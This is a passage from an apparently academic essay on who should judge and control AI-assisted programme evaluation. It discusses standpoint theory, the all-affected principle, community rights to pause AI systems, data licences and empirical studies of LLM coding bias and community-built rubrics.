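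Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Reid's *Vision for an equitable AI world* (2023) urged evaluators to put equity at the centre of the debate about AI. In January 2026, the American Evaluation Association published a week of posts on generative AI and culturally responsive evaluation. Chouinard (2026), who teaches the subject at the University of Victoria, introduced essays by six of her students. She worries that the technology will widen the gap between so-called experts and others, and harm the relationships in which evaluators and communities build knowledge together.

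Several of the students welcome AI for routine work and want people to do the interpreting. Tong (2026), a social worker in child welfare, sees value in translation and plain-language summaries for families, but fears that a model trained on other people's lives will reduce those families to a single story. Bennett Campbell (2026) says that generative AI tends towards the most probable story, whereas her approach requires evaluators to notice contradictions and silences. For example, the most common reading of the words in a polite refusal is the wrong one. Parsons (2026) warns that a model trained mainly on Western data will describe other cultures as an outsider would. Taylor (2026) prefers open-source AI, which communities can inspect and adapt, but points out that communities may lack the money or skills to influence it.

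The agreement among these posts is weak evidence, since the writers took the same course and answered the same question. Only McLeod (2026) reports results. Her Canadian non-profit used to match mentors with mentees through paid software whose algorithm the staff couldn't inspect. Many participants dropped out, and some felt mismatched. Now ChatGPT condenses the applications, but the staff also read every word and discuss each match until they all agree. McLeod reports record-low dropout over two cohorts and a rating of 4.9 out of 5. The organisation redesigned the programme at the same time, so better matching may not explain all the improvement. The new process also takes far more staff time.

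### Who gets into the room

Suppose a lead evaluator accepts the argument from knowledge and invites a dialect speaker to a meeting. The woman who comes speaks the standard language well, has a free afternoon and finished the course. She is also one of the dialect speakers whose answers the model was least likely to misread. Even if the lead accepts everything she says, the speakers whose answers the model was most likely to misread will have no more influence than before.

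Táíwò argues in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* that deferring to whoever is present encourages "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. He gives the example of Helen, a freelance journalist who offered him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor from a well-educated Nigerian-American community, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. The advantages that separated him from people there were also the reason he was on the phone with her.

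Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but criticizes how people apply them. He thinks deferring to affected people lets those who defer avoid responsibility for their decisions. He also doubts that suffering makes people wise, since in his experience people learn little from pain. These objections weaken the argument that because affected people have relevant knowledge, the affected person at a particular meeting should decide.

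Pearlman and Williams, whom Tilton and Toole discuss, defend deference. Their example is a non-binary person who says that whimsical signs on gender-neutral toilets, such as mermaids or aliens, are harmful. They hold that someone outside the group has at least an initial duty to accept this, even without being given a reason. Tilton and Toole reply that a person who defers treats the matter as settled and stops asking questions. She won't be able to explain the judgment to anyone else or recognise a similar harm elsewhere. They would give marginalised people's testimony special weight on topics where their experience is relevant, and treat a surprising claim as a reason to investigate.

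Their approach suits most of the questions an evaluation raises, but it seems right to defer to a participant about what she meant in her own interview. If she says she was refusing, it would be odd to ask her for evidence. The team should still keep her original words with the correction, in case she changed her answer because she feared losing a benefit.

Táíwò would rather build new "rooms" than manage the conversation in existing ones. His example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city began drawing its water from the Flint River, and within a month residents reported that it was discoloured and had an alarming smell. The state environmental agency, which had a team of fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later issued a report that left out two contaminated samples and so kept the measured lead within the legal limit.

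Residents could tell from the water's colour and smell that something was wrong, but they needed a laboratory to prove that it contained lead. They joined forces with scientists who had laboratories, gave sample kits to their neighbours and showed that the report was false. The official who had led the change of water source was Black, like many of the people it harmed, so choosing a decision-maker who resembled the residents had not protected them.

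### Three cases

The argument from knowledge applies well to the misread dialect refusals, because the speakers, unlike the lead and the model, know what they meant. Participants should therefore have the final word on their own interviews. To write a general rule for coding refusals, the team should ask several speakers, since one person may not know how people refuse in the next valley. A trained linguist could also help, especially one who has worked with the dialect.

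A statistical error is different. Suppose the team also compares the 400 trainees, 20 from each of 20 towns, with 400 similar people, 20 from each of 20 towns without a course. After a year, 55% of the trainees have jobs, compared with 47% of the others. If the calculation treats everyone as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 8 percentage points is about 1 to 15, so the course seems to have worked.

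But people in one town share a job market, so their results tend to move together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + (20-1)(0.1) = 2.9$$

Here $m$ is the number of people per town, and $\rho$, set at 0.1 in this example, measures how similar people in the same town are. The 400 trainees provide about as much information as 138 independent people would. The margin of error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.9}$, or about 1.7, and the interval becomes roughly −4 to 20, so the data are compatible with no effect.

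Nobody could discover this mistake by taking the course. A dialect speaker has no advantage over the lead here, and neither may be qualified to settle the question. But a trainee might mention that a warehouse opened in her town and hired half the class. This would give the statistician a reason to check how much the towns differ, and perhaps another explanation for the result. A trainee can question the finding in this way, though correcting it requires someone with the right training.

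The hardest case for the argument is a health programme in a district where most carers believe that a child with diarrhoea should drink less. The belief is false and dangerous, because such children can die of dehydration. The programme teaches carers to give more fluid, with sugar and salts to help the body absorb it. A panel of local carers might vote to rate this advice as harmful. If a ministry asked the panel to write the rubric for a health chatbot, an LLM judge applying it could consistently mark down safe answers.

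The carers' experience is real, but it misleads them about the cause. They see that the diarrhoea continues after the child drinks and conclude that the drink is prolonging it. Sharing a widespread belief doesn't make them experts in Collins and Evans's sense, and the safety of the advice should be judged on clinical evidence. But the carers know why families leave the salts unused, whether the water is clean and who decides what a sick child drinks. Evaluators who ignored them might conclude that the advice had failed because people forgot it, when they had understood it and thought it was wrong.

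In Flint, too, officials told residents that a common local belief was mistaken, but there the residents were right. An evaluator can tell the two situations apart by testing the claims, but not by looking at who has credentials or how many people agree. An objection about causes or safety should therefore be investigated even when experts think it is mistaken. The people who raised it should be able to see the test and, if they distrust the agency in charge, have someone else run it.

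Different judgments thus call for different kinds of knowledge:

| Judgment | Knowledge that should carry most weight | What other people can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| What a participant meant | Her own, then that of others who speak as she does | The interviewer's notes and the recording |
| How a programme or chatbot works in daily life | That of users, participants and field staff | Records of attendance, costs or use |
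| Whether it caused a change | Training in statistics and research methods | Local facts that suggest another cause |
| Whether medical advice is safe | Clinical evidence | Reasons why people follow or reject it |
| Whether a result is good enough | No single kind, because the answer also depends on values | Facts about who gains and who loses |

Many disputes involve several of these judgments at once. Suppose the team reports that "60% of dialect speakers were satisfied, so the course works for them". A participant can say whether the team misunderstood her answer, and an analyst can check the percentage, but neither has expertise that settles whether 60% is enough. The team has to separate these questions before deciding whose judgment should count most.

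## Who has the power to set criteria and stop an evaluation

If expertise can't settle whether 60% satisfaction is enough, somebody needs the authority to decide. One argument for sharing that authority with the participants is that they have to live with the result, which entitles them to a say even if they tell the evaluators nothing new.

This argument and the argument from knowledge can favour different people. The argument from knowledge supports including a linguist who has studied the dialect and could improve the coding, even though the course won't change her life. The argument from power supports including a trainee who could lose her place if the funder closes the course, even though her opinions are already in the transcripts and she may add no information. National Academies guidance on deliberation similarly separates the normative reason for participation, democracy itself,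 from the hope that it will produce more rational or legitimate decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) lists democratic legitimacy as one of four grounds for community participation, separate from people's freedom to form their own beliefs.

### The argument from power

The argument has four premises:

1. Criteria contain judgments about what matters, which evidence alone can't settle.
2. Evaluations lead to decisions that change people's lives.
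3. People should have a say in decisions that affect their interests.
4. Choosing the criteria, and choosing whether to evaluate at all, largely shapes those decisions.

If all four premises hold, affected people should share the power to set criteria and stop an evaluation. The 60% figure illustrates the first premise. The second is true of only some evaluations, since some reports change nothing.

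If the report counts only how many trainees found work, the funder won't learn from it that the trainees thought the course useless. A funder might still dispute the fourth premise on the grounds that an evaluation only gives advice, and that trainees can have their say when the funder acts on it. But by then the trainees would be arguing against the only figures anyone has.

### Who counts as affected

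The third premise is a version of the all-affected principle. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, state that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects her interests. They base this on personal autonomy, the idea that people should be at least co-authors of the collective decisions that shape their lives. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the principle to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all".

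The usual objection is that the principle doesn't specify who is affected. It leaves open which interests count and whether an effect has to be actual, probable or merely possible. The job-training evaluation affects the trainees and their teachers, but also next year's applicants, local employers and taxpayers. The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that interpreting the principle consistently would give everyone a vote on everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a woman's choice of husband affects the suitors she rejects, but they have no right to a say in it.

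Warren replies that only essential interests count, meaning interests in governing and developing one's own life. This excludes the suitors, because giving them a say would override the woman's control of her own life. It would probably include a trainee who needs work and exclude a taxpayer who contributes a few cents. Somebody still has to decide which interests are essential, and in programme evaluation that is often the commissioner. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* adds that the principle shuts people out, since anyone whose interests don't count loses their say.

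A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to people whom a law or decision binds. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that it works best as part of the all-affected principle. Trainees can usually leave a course, so its evaluation affects them without binding them. A parent under investigation by a child-welfare agency can't leave, and has a claim under both rules.

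### How much say each person gets

The principle also doesn't say how much influence each affected person should have. Suppose all 400 trainees vote on whether a model should code their interviews. The 360 others want it because the report will come sooner, and the 40 dialect speakers oppose it. The outcome depends on how the votes are weighted:

| Rule | How it works | When the 40 dialect speakers win |
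|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Each person has one vote on each decision | Never, since they lose 360 to 40 |
| Proportional votes | A person's vote grows with her stake in this decision | If each has more than nine times the stake of each other trainee |
| Equal quantum | Everyone has one vote's worth of influence to divide among all the decisions | If there are ten decisions, the others spread their votes evenly (36 on this one) and the 40 put everything here |
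| Priority to the worse off | A person's vote counts for more if she is worse off | If they are enough worse off than the rest |

Angell and Huseby defend giving people votes in proportion to their stakes. To the worry that rich people would gain the most influence, they answer that having more money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a stronger interest. A ministry that spent millions on the course would not automatically outvote a trainee who gave up three months' pay to attend. But nobody has a way to measure whether one person's stake is nine times another's.

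Some decisions don't need a vote. Warren notes that people can also have influence through protest, a right to make a claim, or leaving. If each trainee can keep her own interview out of the model, the 40 don't have to win a vote to do so, but they still need a collective say over the shared criteria.

Warren argues that it can be fair to give trainees more say than other citizens over a publicly funded evaluation, because democracies already combine equal rights, such as the vote, with entitlements that depend on a person's situation. For example, only children of school age are entitled to schooling, and nobody thinks this makes other citizens less equal.

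### Democratic, deliberative and empowerment evaluation

Programme evaluators have argued about power since at least the 1970s. MacDonald (1974), in *Evaluation and the Control of Education*, called evaluation a political activity and divided it into three types by its stance towards those who hold power over education. BetterEvaluation's *Democratic evaluation* summarises two of them. Bureaucratic evaluators unconditionally serve the agencies that control resources. Autocratic evaluators also serve those agencies, but as independent experts who own their study and validate policy if the agencies follow their recommendations.

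MacDonald preferred a third type, democratic evaluation, in which the evaluator serves the whole community and carries information between groups that want to know about each other. People who gave information, such as teachers and pupils, could negotiate how the evaluator used it, but this gave them no control over the questions. In *Democracy and Evaluation* (1979), MacDonald accepted that evaluators should serve information needs that the political process had already defined.

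House and Howe's *Deliberative Democratic Evaluation Checklist* (2000) requires more of the evaluator. It calls for inclusion of all relevant interests and values, dialogue so that the groups understand each other, and extensive deliberation before anyone draws conclusions. In the job-training evaluation, the provider's managers, the teachers and the dialect speakers would each explain what a good course should do, and then examine one another's reasons. For example, a manager who cared only about job placements would have to respond to a trainee who had found work but couldn't keep it.

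House and Howe leave the final decision to the evaluator, who structures the discussion, can reject a group's view and remains responsible for valid conclusions. Participants can therefore question the findings but can't require a correction. Even with a binding vote, participants would still need structure, including a chair, an agenda and time to read the evidence. Global Family Research Project's *The Many Forms of Democratic Evaluation* describes an open forum on a controversial high school science programme that the evaluator Jennifer Greene held and considered a complete failure.

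Empowerment evaluation, which the American evaluator David Fetterman introduced in the 1990s, gives more control to a programme's staff and participants, who evaluate the programme themselves while a professional evaluator coaches them. They agree on the programme's mission, rate its main activities from 1 to 10 and discuss the ratings, then set goals and choose evidence of progress. If a trainee rated the timetable 3 and a teacher rated it 8, the trainee would have to explain her rating and the teacher would have to respond.

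### The independence objection

The evaluation theorists Michael Scriven and Daniel Stufflebeam thought this conceded too much. Scriven accepted that teaching people to assess their own programme was useful, but he held that self-assessment can't replace an outsider's judgment, because people tend to favour their own work. Stufflebeam feared that managers would pay for a friendly self-assessment and use the outside evaluator's name to make it credible.

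Fetterman replied that staff are often harder on their programme than outsiders are, because they want it to work, and that an outside evaluation can check the staff's own. The first point may hold for some teams, but it isn't very reassuring when a teacher's job depends on the rating. The second is more persuasive, but in making it Fetterman concedes that self-assessment isn't enough when a funder needs an independent verdict.

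House and Howe answer differently, arguing that leaving out a group's values also biases an evaluation. A team that consults only the ministry has adopted the ministry's idea of success, even if it collects the data impartially. House and Howe still want evaluators to remain independent, and elsewhere they describe evaluation as an institution that can stand apart from advertising and public relations. MacDonald thought evaluators were only partly independent anyway.

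The objection applies most to people whose own work is being evaluated, so the course provider shouldn't control the verdict. Trainees have less reason to favor the course, although some may want it to survive because it pays them an allowance. Giving them a share of the power is less risky if they use it before the results arrive. If they require at the start that the course satisfy at least 70% of every group, they can't lower the figure after seeing that only 60% of dialect speakers were satisfied.

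A power to stop needs more care, since people can use it to bury bad news. It also covers several different decisions:

| What stops | Who could decide | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model's use of one interview | The person interviewed | Too few interviews remain from a small group |
| The model's coding of a whole group | Representatives whom that group chose, until a review ends | Delay |
| The whole evaluation | An independent panel that includes affected people | A bad programme escapes scrutiny |
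| Publication of a finding | An independent panel, only to prevent harm such as exposing someone's identity | Suppression of unwelcome results |

A dialect speaker can have the first of the four powers without the last, so a commissioner who fears censorship has no good reason to withhold every one of them from her.

### The Theory of Interrogative Reasoning

Meme Styles, the founder of Measure, a research and data activism organisation in Texas, makes a right to stop AI systems central to her approach. Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*, present her Theory of Interrogative Reasoning, in which communities question AI systems before harm becomes normal. It applies to AI systems in general, including those that help with evaluation, and starts from three questions:

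- Who is close enough to a harm to recognise it early?
- Whom do institutions believe when they present evidence of it?
- When do those people get the access they need to shape, pause or redirect the system?

Closeness to harm is a form of expertise. Accountability needs several people in the loop, and they have to keep asking questions because bias changes as a system spreads. Communities can describe a harm accurately and still have no effect if institutions don't believe them or if the warning comes too late.

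The theory rejects the "human in the loop", the common safeguard in which one person monitors an AI system and can override it. In *Bringing Communities into the Loop* (Styles and Rangel-Pacheco, 2026), an interview with the Social Science Research Council, Styles calls this safeguard "dangerous". One person brings her own biases to decisions about a whole community, and may never have encountered the harm she is supposed to notice. This describes the lead evaluator who signs off the dialect interviews well. Adding reviewers with no connection to the dialect would leave the same problem, so the theory requires several reviewers who have that connection.

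In the theory, closeness counts as expertise, but it should also give people standing, which they could keep even when they turn out to be wrong. The carers with the mistaken belief about diarrhoea could then still pause a health chatbot that used their data without permission.

Jose Teran, one of the essay's contributors, describes how the right to interrupt might work inside an organisation. Developers would release a system in stages, and reports of harm from the community or unusual statistics would trigger a pause. If half of the 12 misread dialect speakers complained, their six complaints would come from 1.5% of all trainees but 15% of dialect speakers. A rule that paused the model at a 5% complaint rate would work only if the team counted complaints separately for each group.

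Measure is testing the theory with 13 community organisations that use its 12-step evaluation process. In the first step, a language model drafts a statement of the problem the group wants to solve. The group checks whether the draft contains stereotypes or invented facts, leaves people out, or describes a community only by what it lacks, and the model then revises it. Styles and colleagues say the results are incomplete, so there is no evidence yet that groups find more errors this way than a single careful reviewer would.

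### Who would enforce a right to interrupt

Measure has also worked with the city of Austin. By its own account, about 409 residents attended five meetings in 2025 and 2026, and their views informed recommendations for the city's AI policy. Styles describes the aim as shared authority, but neither the essay nor the interview gives an example of residents pausing a system or names a body that could have made the city comply. The essay calls for "escalation pathways" that can halt a deployment, though someone inside the institution would still have to act on the complaint.

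*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires information about what an institution does, a chance for people to debate it, and a judgment with consequences. The strongest arrangements also have an independent forum and a record of enforcement. The Austin meetings met the first two requirements of the test, because residents learned which AI systems the city was using and discussed them, but the city kept the power to judge.

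Under an ordinance in Oakland, California, new surveillance technology needs the city council's approval. The council can approve it only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission, and only if the technology's benefits outweigh its costs. Pandey and Saxena (2026) compared the ordinance with two other US cases in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, a study of 22 public documents. They credit four features: a power to refuse that existed before any particular dispute, a body legally independent of the police, a burden of proof on the city, and yearly reports.

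The commission only makes recommendations to the council, so residents can influence decisions but not veto them. Enforcement also proved difficult. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had withheld documents the commission requested. The commission's nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff to follow up on requests. A right to interrupt an evaluation would face similar problems on a smaller scale. The evaluator's contract could require the team to stop the model when participants object, and let an outside ombudsman withhold the final payment if the team refuses.

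### Licences written by disability organisations

Communities can also set conditions before they hand over their data. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) helped three disability organisations write licences for collections of 400 photographs each, which AI developers could use for training and evaluation. After an interview and a webinar on copyright, each organisation's project lead spent an hour choosing a standard licence and adding clauses to it. All three chose a standard licence that requires users to credit the source and share any adaptations on the same terms.

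The added clauses reflected each organisation's history. A Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments had seen pictures of disabled people turned into jokes, so it banned anyone from modifying its photographs. Another banned using its photographs for surveillance, including facial recognition, or trying to identify the people shown. An organisation for people with dwarfism excluded the pharmaceutical and entertainment sectors because its members did not want companies to use their images to sell treatments or repeat circus stereotypes.

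The pharmaceutical ban fits the argument from power especially well. A drug company might know more about the medical condition than the organisation does, but that wouldn't entitle it to use members' photographs against their wishes.

The project leads doubted that anyone would enforce the terms. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions", and whether the data's owner or the hosting platform, Hugging Face, had to look for breaches. The ban on modification also conflicts with the underlying standard licence, which allows adaptation, so somebody would have to decide which clause governs. Choksi and colleagues suggest that platforms log access to data and let people request its removal. They studied how the leads wrote the licences, but not whether users obeyed them, and one person made the choices for each organisation.

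Unlike a right to interrupt, a licence stays attached to the data and lets the owner take legal action against anyone who breaks its terms. But a small charity first has to discover the breach, perhaps in another country, and then find the money to act. A right to interrupt can work faster if the system's operator is obliged to obey it. Programme evaluators could combine the two by attaching conditions to each interview, such as "people may read this, but no model may". Breaches would be easier to trace than with public photographs, because participants know which team holds their interviews.

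### Families and the Allegheny screening tool

People can be central to a system but absent from its official evaluation, as with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used this AI system since August 2016 to score families' risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its child-welfare hotline. The project included an ethical review, a process evaluation and an impact evaluation. Pandey and Saxena examined eight of the project's documents, beginning with the county's 2014 request for bids.

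The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority, and counted six meetings about the project. The stakeholders named in the process evaluation were agency staff and leaders, caseworkers, supervisors, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that listed families among the participants, and families appeared only as the people the data described.

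In a separate 2019 study, researchers recorded affected families' basic objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. The official documents did not mention anyone raising, considering or rejecting this objection. They did report a discussion of whether the tool would collect new data about families, in which presenters explained that it used only data the county already held. That answered a question about privacy but left open whether the county should use the data in this way.

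The evaluations didn't address the families' question either. The 2017 ethical review found the tool appropriate largely because it predicted risk more accurately than the alternatives. A 2024 evaluation measured accuracy and racial differences in which calls led to an investigation. Such measures matter. An independent study found that the algorithm alone produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children, which workers reduced to 9% by using their own judgment. But a tool could be perfectly accurate, have no racial disparity, and still treat poverty as a danger sign. An evaluation that measures only accuracy and disparity gives no basis for objecting to that.

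Pandey and Saxena call this pattern the "legibility trap". Institutions choose the categories for recording public input before they hear any, so they lose the objections that would limit them most. In the job-training evaluation, a complaint form might offer "wrong code" and "wrong translation" but no way to say "don't use a model on our interviews". The team would have to answer objections to the evaluation itself and let participants add categories, because keeping better records of the first two complaints wouldn't help.

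Documents are good evidence of which people an agency named, which questions it asked evaluators and what it put on record. They can't show what people said at the six meetings, whether an advocacy group brought a parent along, or whether officials privately discussed the poverty objection and dismissed it. The county's records are also an incomplete guide to what its developers had heard. At least one person involved in the tool knew about the objection, because the county's 2017 development report had a lead author who also co-wrote the 2019 study.

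The coding also required judgment. Two researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed. They chose three US cases because the cases differed from one another, so the study can't show how common the pattern is. It also can't show that families would have changed the tool if the county had invited them. It does show that a reader of the official evaluations would not have learned of the families' main objection.

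### Commissioners, vendors and participation without influence

The commissioner of a programme evaluation usually writes the questions, sets the budget and decides what to do with the report, and much of this happens before anyone contacts a participant. A community panel that first meets after the contract is signed may find that the budget funds only one measure, such as "jobs after six months". To share the power to set criteria, a commissioner would have to involve participants in writing the terms of reference or leave the criteria open until the panel has met.

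Contracts with technology companies can settle decisions just as early. Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. When the council voted on extending it in 2020, residents were arguing against a system already in use. One councilmember defended the extension by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool. According to Pandey and Saxena, the council's discussion did not address the objection that police in a majority-Black city were using racially biased technology that predominantly white cities were banning.

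The council passed an ordinance in 2021 that required a hearing and a vote before police acquired new surveillance technology. The ordinance also let the police continue or expand surveillance without approval in "exigent circumstances", which they could define themselves. A right to pause an evaluation would be just as weak if the lead could suspend that right whenever a deadline was urgent.

The vendor of an AI model can change the model halfway through the coding, withdraw it or refuse to provide records of what it did, and neither the commissioner nor the participants can easily take over these powers. An evaluation team can at least choose a vendor that agrees to keep one version available, supply logs and not train on the interviews. If no vendor agrees, the team can still code the interviews by hand.

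Institutions may invite people for reasons that don't require listening to them. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who organise participation in environmental policy, and found that most of their reasons for doing so were instrumental or legal. An official who needs a record of consultation has met that need once the meeting ends. Tawana Petty, who spent years campaigning against facial recognition in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly asking people for input and never responding is itself a harm, because it wears down their ability to act politically, though one activist's account can't establish how widespread this harm is.

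### Paying participants

People who take part in oversight often work for free alongside salaried professionals, which favours those with free time during the day. Oakland's volunteers had to oversee a police department in their spare time, while the disability organisations had contracts that paid for their time on the research.

Payment need not be expensive compared with the rest of an evaluation. Paying 20 trainees $25 an hour to attend six three-hour meetings would cost $9,000, less than a third of what Nelson and colleagues saved by using AI on one evaluation in Niger. Reading time, travel, childcare and interpreters would add to the cost, and the organisers should check that the fee doesn't reduce anyone's welfare benefits.

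A panel member who depends on the fee may hesitate to criticise whoever pays it. The commissioner could reduce this pressure by giving the whole sum at the start to an independent organisation, which would then pay every member the same fee whatever the panel decides. Members should receive the fee even if they vote to stop the evaluation after the first meeting.

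## What studies of community involvement in AI evaluation have found

A panel of participants might improve an evaluation partly because models misread some people more than others. Ashwin and colleagues measured this in their study of Rohingya refugees and their hosts in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh.

### Errors that depended on the respondent

The team had 2,407 interviews in which parents talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of them by hand. The researchers compared how the sociologists and three language models applied 19 codes. The models were ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. One code, "religious aspirations", covered parents who hoped, for example, that a child would become an Islamic scholar. For each code, the models received a definition and four worked examples, and had to explain their choices.

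The models overapplied most codes, some much more than others. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in ChatGPT's. An evaluator who relied on ChatGPT would have described the parents as far more secular than the sociologists' coding showed.

For many of the 19 codes, facts such as a respondent's sex, education or refugee status also predicted the models' errors. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children more often than hosts did, and the child's sex made no clear difference. In ChatGPT's coding, the difference between refugees and hosts disappeared and parents whose eldest child was a boy seemed to have lower ambitions, so a charity relying on it could have designed its school programme for the wrong families.

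ChatGPT's codes were 90.9% accurate, but many codes were rare, which makes high accuracy easy to reach. A model that never applied a code found in 3% of answers would be 97% accurate on that code and miss every case. On the F1 score, which penalizes missed cases, ChatGPT averaged 0.41 and the Llama models less than 0.3. Small statistical models that the team trained on the sociologists' codes averaged 0.54, and their errors varied with the respondent for only one of the 19 codes.

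These language models date from 2023, and their figures cannot be applied to current models. Ashwin and colleagues' 2025 journal version lists the newer Llama 3 among its keywords and reaches the same conclusion, but Llama 3 is already two years old. The researchers suspect that the problem will persist as models improve, but it is not known how often a 2026 model would make such errors on these interviews. Their practical advice depends less on the model's age, because a team needs good human codes to check any model for bias.

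Sociologists produced the human codes in this study, so it compares models with trained professionals. It doesn't show whether refugees would have accepted the sociologists' coding. On its own, the study supports hiring skilled coders as much as it supports involving the community.

### Three findings that are easy to confuse

Studies that do involve affected people can support three different conclusions:

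- People noticed things that evaluators or models had missed.
- Their criteria changed the scores.
- The evaluation became more accurate or led to better decisions.

Suppose dialect speakers in the job-training example ask the team to rate how useful the course was, as well as how satisfied people were. They have identified something the ratings left out. If the course's overall rating then falls from 4 to 3, their criterion has also changed the score. To show that 3 is more accurate, the team would need evidence that doesn't come from the people who proposed the criterion, such as whether trainees later used what they had learned. Even then, the more accurate rating would not have affected the funder's decision if the funder would have renewed the course at either rating.

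Four studies from 2026 are relevant to these conclusions. Three are about evaluating AI systems, and the fourth is about an AI tool that codes classroom talk, which is closer to programme evaluation.

### Rubrics for canes, drums and boats

Johnson and colleagues held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects that matter in its culture. Participants looked at 10 or 16 pictures of each object, some AI-generated and some real photographs, and said which ones the public could see as a fair depiction. Blind participants heard descriptions of the pictures. The researchers turned the participants' comments into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, and an image passed only if it met every criterion.

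The researchers also had GPT-4o write a rubric for each object. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, a device that blind people use to write and read by touch, required a display that gives visual feedback. Its rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. But its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border, overlapped substantially with the one from the Kerala workshops, so the participants added little factual knowledge in that case. Newer models may narrow the gap for other objects too.

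The participants also contributed preferences about how others see them, which a better-informed model would not replace. Notetakers commonly have either a braille or an ordinary keyboard, so a picture showing either is accurate. Blind participants preferred the braille keyboard because it emphasises reading by touch and fits their campaign for public investment in accessible technology.

The study is good evidence that participants noticed different things. It is weaker evidence of whether their criteria changed the scores, because the researchers compared the two sets of rubrics criterion by criterion and did not score the same images with both. It also can't show that the community rubrics were more accurate. When a researcher applied them to the workshop images, the results matched the majority of participants for over 80% of the images, but the rubrics came from those same participants'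 comments, a limitation Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also disagreed on 33% of the images, and the researchers dropped the most contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape.

The team then tested whether an LLM judge could apply the rubrics. Five image generators produced 50 new pictures of each object. GPT-4o and the researcher who had led the relevant workshops each judged all of them. They agreed on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. However, most of the pictures were bad, and this makes agreement easy. The last column below shows how often a judge that rejected every picture unseen would have agreed with the researcher:

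| Object | Researcher passed | GPT-4o passed | Agreement | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

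For five of the six objects, rejecting everything would have done at least as well as GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa is about 0.67 for the cane but only 0.14 for the board game.

GPT-4o judged obvious features well but shapes and arrangements badly. It agreed with the researcher on whether a cane was white in 98% of images, but on whether braille cells were valid in only 39%. Participants considered many of the criteria it handled badly highly important. Even sound criteria written by a community can therefore lose much of their value when a model applies them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model may do better, but a team would have to check each criterion separately to know.

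### Scores learned from a community's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* used image ratings instead of written criteria. The lead at each of the three disability organisations rated 300 images. The study then adjusted Phi-4-Multimodal, a Microsoft model that processes text and images, to predict these ratings, and called the result a Community Scorer.

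They tested each scorer on 90 to 120 new images that the same lead had rated. Their main measure was Kendall's $\tau$, which compares how a scorer and the lead rank every possible pair of images. Leaving ties aside, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.50, they agree on the order of 75% of pairs. The table compares the Community Scorers with the same model before training and with LLaVAScore, the strongest ready-made metric overall.

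| Organisation | Untrained model | LLaVAScore | Community Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with visual impairments, Kenya | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| People of short stature, Kenya | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| People with dwarfism, US | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The ratings changed the scores, and the improvement over the untrained model was statistically significant for all three organisations. The improvement over LLaVAScore was not significant for any of them after the researchers corrected for three comparisons. With so few images, the results are compatible with either a useful gain or almost none. The abstract's claim that the scorers align significantly better than widely used metrics is therefore too strong for LLaVAScore, the best of those metrics.

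The researchers also used the scorers as filters. The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of images, good or bad. The Community Scorers let through only 20% to 50% of the images the leads had rated as poor, and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. Of the results in the four studies, this one comes closest to showing a better decision. But the leads' own ratings determined which images were good, and the researchers did not ask users or other community members whether the filtered set was better.

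A lead's ratings are also an imperfect standard. When one lead rated some images again after six months, the two rounds had a weighted kappa of 0.54, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones. Most of the changes were by a single point, so the lead's views were fairly stable, but nobody could expect a scorer to match them exactly.

The study shows that a few hundred relevant ratings improve a weak judge, but not how much of the improvement depended on who supplied them. The researchers could have tested this by having an experienced evaluator rate the same 300 images, training a second scorer on those ratings, and comparing how well the two scorers predicted the community's judgments.

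### Students who disputed the codes for their own talk

In *When Youth Enter The Chat*, Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 label each sentence that students said to one another in American maths lessons, using labels such as "off-task", "question" and "claim". To check the model, six current or former educators had coded five transcripts containing more than 41,000 utterances. The first author then showed four students from one eighth-grade class the model's labels for their own conversations and asked whether they agreed.

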